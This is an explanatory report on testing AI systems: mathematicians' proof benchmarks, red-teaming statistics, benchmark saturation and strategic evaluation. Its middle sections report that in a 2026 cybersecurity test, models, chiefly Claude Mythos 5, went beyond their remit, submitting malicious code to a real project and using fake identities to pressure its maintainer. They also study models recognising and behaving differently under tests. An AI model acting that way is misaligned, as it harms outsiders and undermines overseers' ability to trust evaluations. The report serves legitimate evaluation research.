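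Abouzaid and colleagues didn't call this first batch of ten questions a benchmark, because it was too small and had no formal grading scheme. They had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand. They turned off data sharing, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Staff suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

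OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but some of the proofs were nearly impossible to check. Readers also couldn't always tell how much of the work the systems had done without human help.

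For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran every test themselves and accepted only publicly available models. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave four systems 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. Thirty specialists graded the 39 solutions, with two or three assigned to each. The solutions carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, and the graders did not know which system had written which.

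A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Filling a gap in a proof counted as a minor revision if the referee judged that a specialist could be trusted to do it without anyone checking the repair. Referees could not fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls several companies' models, passed on six. GPT-5.5 Pro and a system from the University of California, Los Angeles passed on five each, and a system from Princeton passed on one. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven", probably because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from submitting anything for problem 6. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved that problem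 too.

The referees sometimes disagreed. One called ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 flawless, while another wanted minor revisions. On problem 8, they debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim it wrongly presented as a known result from the literature. They thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof before rejecting the solution. None of the disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe was about whether a solution should pass or fail. This is good agreement, though the referees weren't fully independent, because they met in one place, could ask each other for clarification, and came from lists supplied by the problems' authors.

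Expertise mattered for catching errors. GPT-5.5 Pro's proof for problem 4 derived the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contained no such theorem. On problem 5, it cited a real result but stated it too strongly, a mistake that the referees thought a non-specialist would struggle to find.

The mathematicians had also recorded how long each problem took them, but those times poorly predicted how hard the problems were for AI.

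| Problem | Time its human authors needed | Solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (combinatorial topology) | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1 (computability theory) | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | About two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 5 (random differential equations) | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6 (lattice theory) | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

Closeness to published work may explain more. In problem 2, the geometer Richard Schwartz had altered a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already proved, so that nobody could simply apply his published result. Three systems recognised the connection and adapted his proof, copying some of its labels. Two of them didn't cite his paper. Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Passing this problem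 is therefore evidence that a system can find and adapt an argument, which is useful in research but different from inventing one.

### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems on ten more problems in October 2026, raising the limit on human proofs from 8 pages to 12. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and solutions scoring 0.5 or above counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) names the models.

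| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reported that at least one system had solved each problem, and that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each solved two more than in June. With only ten questions, a gain of two could be luck, and the questions were different from June's. The fall in cost is clearer, from $117 in June to $36 in October for OpenAI's model.

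Software built around a model didn't always help. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved fewer problems than Astra did alone. ProofCouncil solved more but cost $1,888.

Negative marks were meant to discourage bluffing. If a sound proof earned 1 and a bad one −1, a system with probability $p$ of being right would have an expected score of $2p - 1$ per submission, so it should submit only when $p$ is above one half. Siege skipped five problems and got three of its five submissions right. Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so in this small sample, skipping problems didn't make Siege's answers more reliable.

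First Proof can't reuse a batch after publishing it. Other developers can still run their systems on the old problems, but they don't have access to First Proof's 30 referees. *Continual Graph Memory* describes one such run, in which a language model compared each result with the published answer but did not review the proof. The next official batch is due in January 2027.

### Problems that nobody has solved

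An open problem has no answer key to leak, and a solution is valuable in itself. OpenAI argued in February that novel research was perhaps the most important way to evaluate next-generation models, because benchmarks miss some of the hardest parts of research, such as choosing the right abstractions.

But parts of an answer can still leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum from a model that repeats a forgotten solution to one that combines known techniques in a new way. It can be hard to tell where a result falls. Unpublished work is even harder to trace. In *After Math*, for example, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount the debate over who deserved credit after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his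 unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

An open problem also works only once as a test of discovery. After one system's solution is published, later systems may have had access to it, so nobody can compare their results fairly with the first. Nobody knows beforehand how difficult the problem is, either, because a conjecture may be open after generations of specialists failed to prove it, or because its author posed it recently and nobody else has tried.

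Announced solutions are weak evidence of a success rate because companies don't usually list their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the cost and the amount of human guidance are often unknown. Terence Tao made similar complaints in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. In the accompanying essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he cites First Proof as an independent assessment under controlled conditions.

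When OpenAI released hundreds of results on October 6, it disclosed how many problems its model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results, or about 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

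### The Fields medallists' declaration

On September 11, 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against using mathematical problems as AI benchmarks. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) includes the text and explains that it grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories. They accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields, but object that the companies' push to solve such problems is "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community", because the companies and mathematicians want different things.

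According to Huxiu's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), a Chinese article on why AI progress is getting harder to measure, rushed announcements leave too little time to write proofs carefully, draw out the methods and check the literature, which creates a serious risk of plagiarism. The article reports Tao's view that good problems are a "non-renewable resource". A field may take years to find a question that is hard but approachable, and people often develop new methods while working on it.

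This is mostly an argument about harm to mathematics, so it could be right even if open problems are excellent tests. It applies less to First Proof, whose authors solve the problems before any AI system tries them. Referees still have to read the AI proofs, but they agree to do it and receive some research funding.

OpenAI's October release came less than four weeks after the declaration. The next day, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work. It added that OpenAI had cited an advisory group on mathematics and AI in its own support, but that the group had opened its advice by saying companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. Outsiders can't examine these models. First Proof also turned down offers to test internal models, according to Harvard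 FAS.

### Proof checkers and referees

About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the accepted axioms, regardless of who wrote or reads the proof. Lean would reject a false lemma like the ones in the First Proof submissions.

Someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians meant. Nobody had done this for OpenAI's results when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. Loose wording is a problem even before translation into Lean. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. One "counterexample" was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. Both may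 refute the conjecture as written, but the mathematicians who posed it had probably just forgotten to exclude them. A proof checker would accept such an answer instead of sending the problem back for the missing condition, as a referee would.

Some questions have no single formal statement to check. Problem 9 in First Proof's second batch asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, that is, a natural collection of objects that each coefficient counts. Three systems gave three different correct answers. Lean could verify that each formula gives the right numbers, but the referees also had opinions on which answer was most natural. A fully formal version of the question would have to leave out naturalness.

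Lean also doesn't check whether a proof cites earlier work properly or is clearly written. In First Proof's third batch, referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and they found the writing generally weak.

The choice of problems affects the success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark consists of 68 open questions posed by Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) used a much larger share of the open Erdős problems, as well as conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

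| Problems | How the testers chose them | Resolved | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures from recent papers | At random, one per paper | About 105 of 200 (53%) | A language model |
| Number-sequence conjectures | From an online encyclopedia | 44 of 492 (9%) | Lean |
| Erdős problems, May 2026 | A broad set | 9 of 353 (3%) | Lean |
| Erdős problems, from August 2026 | By an expert, for interest and difficulty | About 2 of 68 (3%) | Lean |

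The models, budgets and standards of proof differed, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from choosing harder problems. The 53% is also the least certain figure, because the solutions were checked by another copy of the model that wrote them. Still, the contrast is hard to dismiss given how much the budgets differed. Jenne and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra Pro the 92 conjectures that two weaker models had failed to settle, and it proposed solutions to 17 of them at a median cost of $1.71 per conjecture. On the Erdős problems that Bloom selected, GPT-6 Astra had $300 for each and solved about two, while the other four systems solved none.

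## Red teams and expert examiners in safety testing

A red team tries to make a system go wrong and records what it tried and what happened, whereas First Proof's referees checked for correct answers. A developer may recruit specialists in a field such as chemistry or computer security, members of the public, or its own staff, or it may use another AI model. Developers use the findings to fix problems and cite the results as evidence that a model is safe.

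### An early exercise with 324 workers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Anthropic paid 324 online workers in the United States to try to get AI assistants to say obnoxious, offensive or harmful things. Each worker wrote a short plan, then held an open-ended conversation with a randomly assigned model. The model gave two replies to every message, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Afterwards the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Anthropic let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

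Workers hired by Anthropic made 38,961 red-team attempts on models of three sizes and four types, and counted about 35% as successes. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. Anthropic paid workers for each set of five conversations, so some saved time by sending the same request repeatedly with a word or two changed.

One of the results contradicted an earlier fixed test. Anthropic had found that showing a model examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversations made it less toxic on a standard set of prompts. The red team found models with these examples about as easy to attack as models without them. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the standard prompts were less adversarial than the human attackers. A developer who had relied on the fixed test would have overestimated how well the examples protected the model.

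### What counts as a success

To measure how much people agreed about success, Anthropic had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attempts on the scale the original worker had used. The four ratings, including the original worker's, had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. They call this poor to fair agreement.

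Some of the disagreement may come from the question, which asked how well the worker had got the assistant to "say something bad". In 916 attempts, for example, workers tried to obtain personal information, and the assistants gave out some addresses that turned out to be invented. A reviewer could count this as a success because the assistant handed over an address, or as a failure because the address wasn't real. Reviewers also couldn't always judge technical answers, because nobody knew whether they had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

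The choice of measure also affected what the study found about larger models. Size made no clear difference in the workers' own ratings, but models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, according to an automatic harmlessness score. Anthropic had trained those models to do well on that same score, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks.

Researchers still haven't agreed on what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that many take their criteria from earlier datasets or grading programs without stating them. It also grades the same model outputs for harm using eight methods. The choice of method and cutoff changed the success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. The experiment used only two models and one human annotator, but a ranking that can change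 with the grading method or cutoff is a poor basis for choosing the safer model.

Asking narrower questions may help annotators agree. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with separate scores for refusal, harmful content, helpfulness and comprehension. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00, and the annotators disagreed about harmful content in fewer than 5% of cases. The kappa of 1.00 was for refusals, which a program had already flagged before the annotators checked them. Agreement on the other scores was still higher than in Anthropic's study.

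### Different teams, different failures

Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Their main results held after they corrected for this and for the most prolific workers. Gaps in what the workers tried were a bigger problem. The models were trained on computer code, but none of the 38,961 attempts involved writing programs. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

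In the NIST pilot, too, the kind of tester who found the most risk varied by application. In the African-language exercise, the rate at which most models refused harmful requests also varied quite a bit by language, so a team that worked only in English would have reported a different result.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites studies in which automated red teams had broader coverage but lacked the understanding of context needed to recognise real-world harms. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an AI auditor draws out of a model can depend on the background material the auditor receives, so the same program can produce different findings. A more direct way to measure how much teams differ would be to give several of them the same model and the same number of hours, then count the failures they found in common.

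There is less evidence on whether people's backgrounds explain their disagreements. In Anthropic's survey of 115 of its workers, 82% described themselves as white and most had a college degree. But the survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues couldn't link anyone's background to their attacks. The African-language exercise found no systematic drop in agreement between English and the other two languages, but it didn't compare people by background.

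### How the count depends on effort

A red team that tries harder will usually find more. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each independent attempt has a probability $p = 1\%$ of exposing a failure, ten attempts find at least one failure about 10% of the time, 100 attempts 63% of the time, and 300 attempts 95% of the time. So a report of no failures means little without the number of attempts. A team that has made 100 independent attempts without finding a failure can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%.

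Results also depend on what counts as one attempt. Anthropic's workers saw two replies to each message, which gave them two chances to find a harmful one. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being harmful, 100 messages would produce at least one harmful reply 87% of the time, compared with 63% for one reply per message.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a team's 100 attempts consist of ten ideas, each tried ten times, and an idea either always works or never does. If 1% of ideas work, the chance of finding one that does is about 10%, the same as for ten independent attempts. So a few workers who reuse their favourite tricks can make many attempts and still test few different ideas.

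In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes, "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model past its safeguards). How reassuring this is depends on how many people looked, for how long, and how varied their attempts were.

The count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches the records afterwards, so a company can report too few incidents in good faith. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found no further case as serious.

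### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

"Expert elicitation" can mean specialists drawing out everything a model can do, or specialists giving their own opinion of a risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attempted the first in July 2026, when it tested seven models on two simulated computer networks. In each run, a model had to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute allowed internet access and had the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off because it wanted to know what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker.

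Such choices by specialists can greatly change a conclusion about ability, as OpenAI's changes to the ARC-AGI-3 setup did. In AISI's test, the extra freedom also exposed behaviour nobody was looking for. On July 28 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the test. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

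Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, none of which would have appeared in a score for solving the challenge. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted beyond its remit in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, an evaluator who ran it five times would have had about a 30% chance of never seeing it do so. The attack on the open-source project occurred in one run. If its true rate was one in 43, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it would not appear in another 43 runs.

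Even these figures are uncertain, because the runs weren't independent. One copy of the model left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later copies found and used them. AISI also found that it had set up some runs incorrectly, making the task appear to the model to be unsolvable without going out of bounds. This error may have encouraged the behaviour but can't fully explain it, since Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

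### Replaying one moment with a condition changed

A single attack shows that the model can attack, but not why it did. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it may have attacked only because it misunderstood the situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident.

On long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The AISI team produced such a summary at the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another program, with no internet access, made up realistic responses to the model's actions. The team repeated this with different selections of up to 16 added facts.

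The misunderstanding did not matter much. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the team observed, even with all 16 facts about the victim in its summary, so the facts made no measurable difference. When the team added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

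These rates apply to a model that has already prepared an attack, which happened in very few of the original runs. They don't show how often Mythos 5 would start one. The prohibition was also in an unusual place, since an operator would normally put it in the model's instructions rather than in a summary of its work.

The team also asked the model about the same situation instead of letting it act. With about four of the facts added, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. An examiner who had only interviewed the model would have formed a much better impression of it than one who watched it work. Five of the six other models in the replay also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

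### A hundred new scenarios

To see whether the behaviour extended beyond one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. Every model faced the same scenarios, but Claude Opus 5 improvised the outside world's responses as each model acted. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it stopped before doing so.

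| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
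| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 probably mean different things. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it considered the attack wrong. GPT-5.5 did so mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier. The true rates could also be above zero. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies roughly 300 runs or more, and if Opus 5.5 had 300, its true rate could still be as high as 1%.

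Benchmark scores would not have predicted these differences. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code about 200 times less often than Mythos 5. A lack of skill can't explain this, because Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests.

### Specialists' judgement of a risk

Laboratories also have to decide how dangerous a model is overall, and they have no scoring rule for this. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model couldn't replace the rare experts a novel weapon would require.

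According to the same document, the model is well below Anthropic's researchers and engineers in automated AI research. Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, solved 99.1% of the tasks in the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Both findings can be true because fixing a bug that someone else has described is only a small part of a researcher's job. But a reader who saw only the benchmark score could easily conclude that the model was ready to replace the engineers.

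Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. The judgement about weapons stayed the same because Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying. The specialists gave more weight to these weaknesses than to average scores.

A few recent incidents in cybersecurity tests influenced Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models more than any published score did. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised that estimate from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

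Anthropic has an interest in finding its own models safe enough to release, and outsiders can't rerun a judgement the way they can rerun a benchmark. METR tested Mythos 5.1 independently, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's assessment of automated AI research. This is useful support, but it covers only one of the risks.

### Whether models notice an improvised test

The newer Claude models in AISI's scenarios may have behaved better because Anthropic trained them better, or because they recognised that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the team asked it afterwards, it identified the purpose 45% of the time. Later Claude models suspected a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't separate the two explanations, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos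 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing over which is right.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may do things it would avoid doing to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, although the attacks violated its instructions either way.

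Models can recognise fixed benchmarks fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. Asking directly gives something like an upper limit, since a model at work might never consider the question. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and real ones, whether or not a model mentioned the difference.

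Models seem to recognize tests that an AI auditor improvises. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study in which models rated such audits less realistic than matched records of real use 95% of the time. When the auditor drafted several versions of each message and revised them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit more realistic than the real record 26% of the time, up from 10%. An audit indistinguishable from real use would reach 50%. Careful design can make tests harder to recognize, at least for some models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports a setup that the tested models couldn't reliably distinguish from real deployment.

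Nobody seems to have measured whether models detect testing by human red teamers less often than testing by fixed benchmarks or AI auditors. Human red teamers may be harder to detect because they write informally and react to what they read, traits that one question in *EvalDetectBench* treats as signs of real use. But they also keep steering the conversation towards something forbidden, which may give the test away. A fair comparison would need all three kinds of test to cover the same topics, alongside real conversations about those topics.

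Counting how often a model notices it is being tested does not show how noticing affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out would be to replay the same audits without the clues that they are tests, as AISI did with facts about the maintainer.

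## Which tests resist leakage and gaming

An AI system can score higher on a test than it deserves in the same ways a student can. It may already know the answers, have practised that type of question until it became routine, or have learned what the scorer rewards, as a student might learn that an examiner likes long essays.

Secret or newly written questions protect against leaked answers but not against practice. Scoring with a program instead of human judges removes the influence of the judges' taste, but a system can still exploit faults in the program. Each score a developer receives also reveals something about the test set, even if the questions are secret. *BAITBENCH* (2026) counts both test items that closely resemble the training data and repeated querying of the same held-out set as leakage. Repeated querying would include testing many versions of a model and keeping the best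 one.

The table gives the most serious risk in each of the eight cases, though most of them face more than one.

| Case | Main risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified | Knowing the answers | Models recited the original repairs for some SWE-bench tasks |
| Turing test | Learning what the scorer rewards | A casual persona doubled GPT-4.5's score |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Practice | About 40,000 similar questions helped RoBERTa reach 90.1% |
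| Dynabench | Practice | Developers trained on earlier rounds, as the designers intended |
| Chatbot Arena | Learning what the scorer rewards | Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to voters' preferences |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Practice | Developers could train on similar games, though nobody has shown that they did |
| Mathematicians as examiners | Knowing the answers | OpenAI could see nearly all of FrontierMath's problems and solutions |
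| Red teams | Learning what the scorer rewards | Anthropic trained some models on the harmlessness score that it later used to compare them |

Leaked answers are a minor problem for the Turing test, Chatbot Arena and red-teaming, because people make up new questions, but these tests have a weak point in the scorer. Switching from fixed questions to improvised ones may therefore replace one source of inflated scores with another that can be harder to detect. Asking a model to recite an answer may reveal that it has memorised it, but a model tuned to please voters looks the same as a good one.

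### Sixty benchmarks compared

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features that help a benchmark last. They chose 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly those that developers often report or researchers often cite, and took the top five scores on each from public leaderboards. They call a benchmark stagnated rather than saturated if the top models' scores are indistinguishable but well below the highest score the benchmark seems to allow, because better models may still pull ahead.

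Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, $s_1$ and $s_5$, with the uncertainty $u$ in that gap. For a benchmark with $n$ questions,

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{u}\right)^2}.$$

The index falls from near 1 toward 0 as the gap in scores grows relative to the uncertainty. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 came fifth with 98.2%. The uncertainty is about 3.4 points, so the 1-point gap gives an index of 0.92.

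Akhtar and colleagues call a saturation index of 0.7 or more high, and 0.9 or more very high. By this measure, saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high for 14 of those.

That count depends on an unusual choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$, instead of the $n$ in the ordinary standard error, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the ordinary formula, the uncertainty for Math-500 falls to about 0.7 points and its index to 0.14, which would put it in the low band. When they tried the ordinary formula on all 60 benchmarks, the order changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

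The index also measures only the gap between models, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a benchmark whose organisers regularly add new questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the top models scored only about 79% on it.

### What predicted saturation, and what didn't

A benchmark's age and its number of questions most consistently predicted its index. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age still mattered when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together. They think developers optimise for a test more the longer it stays in use. But models also improve over time, so an old test would probably saturate even if nobody had trained for it.

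Larger benchmarks had lower indices, partly because of the formula. If Math-500 had 50,000 questions and the same scores, its index would be 0.42 instead of 0.92. The advice to use larger benchmarks is still sound, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

Some supposed safeguards made no measurable difference to a benchmark's durability. Benchmarks with free-form answers did no better than multiple-choice ones, and obscure benchmarks did no better than popular ones of the same age. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also about 16 months newer on average.

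Private test sets had about the same saturation as public ones, but only four of the study's 60 benchmarks were private. That is far too few to support the EvalEval Coalition's (2026) claim, in slides about its study, that private sets have "no protective effect" once developers know what kind of questions to expect. Even if none of the four had been saturated, this would have been only modest evidence that secrecy helps, because there would be about a 7% chance of that result if private sets saturated at the same 48% rate as the whole collection.

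Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether secrecy prevents inflated scores. Models can saturate a private test because they have mastered its subject. Scores on a public test can all be inflated and still differ enough to separate the models. Measuring the benefit of secrecy would require comparing results on public and hidden questions of the same difficulty, as Scale AI tried to do with GSM1k.

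Benchmarks made by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, though Akhtar and colleagues are cautious about this because the crowdsourced sets were generally older. They also cite ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years, but that example is now out of date. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize's score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on FrontierMath, another expert-made set among the 60, rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Expert writing may delay saturation, but these two cases suggest that the delay is short when models are improving quickly.

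### Developers who learn what a test covers

Suppose people need an AI model to have ten equally important skills, and a benchmark tests six of them. A developer who wants a high score will concentrate on those six, even if no questions leak. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues at Stanford and Harvard, analyses this problem as a game. In the game, the evaluator wants models to be good at everything that matters but knows only some of the relevant tasks. The developer may know about others but cares only about its score.

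They write the value of a model $\theta$ to society as

$$\sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta),$$

where $f(\theta)$ is the model's score on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is that task's share of real use. The evaluator announces how it will score models, the developer chooses a model, and the evaluator then runs the test. If the evaluator also announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer's best move is to train for that list. Truong and colleagues prove that no such list can guarantee the best result for society if it omits some of the tasks that matter.

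The evaluator can do better by keeping its tasks secret and picking one at random after the developer has chosen a model. In the example, a developer who thinks all ten skills are equally likely to come up should train for all ten. The evaluator still can't test four of them, so this works only because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the developer's beliefs are. Let $D$ be the distance between what the developer expects on the test and what matters in real use, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Let $B$ be the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a single task. The loss to society compared with the best possible model is then at most

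$$4BD.$$

If the developer's expectations match real use exactly, the loss is zero. But the loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, so the formula is informative only when $D$ is below a quarter. A developer who badly misjudges what matters could still produce a poor model.

A score based on one task is also very noisy. Testing $k$ tasks per round reduces the variance roughly in proportion to $1/k$, but shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues bound the loss after $t$ rounds for a developer who knows of all $N$ tasks, starts with accurate beliefs about real use, and then updates them to fit the tasks it sees:

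$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + N}.$$

With 400 tasks, this guarantee becomes empty after 134 rounds if the evaluator tests one task per round, and after five rounds if it tests 32.

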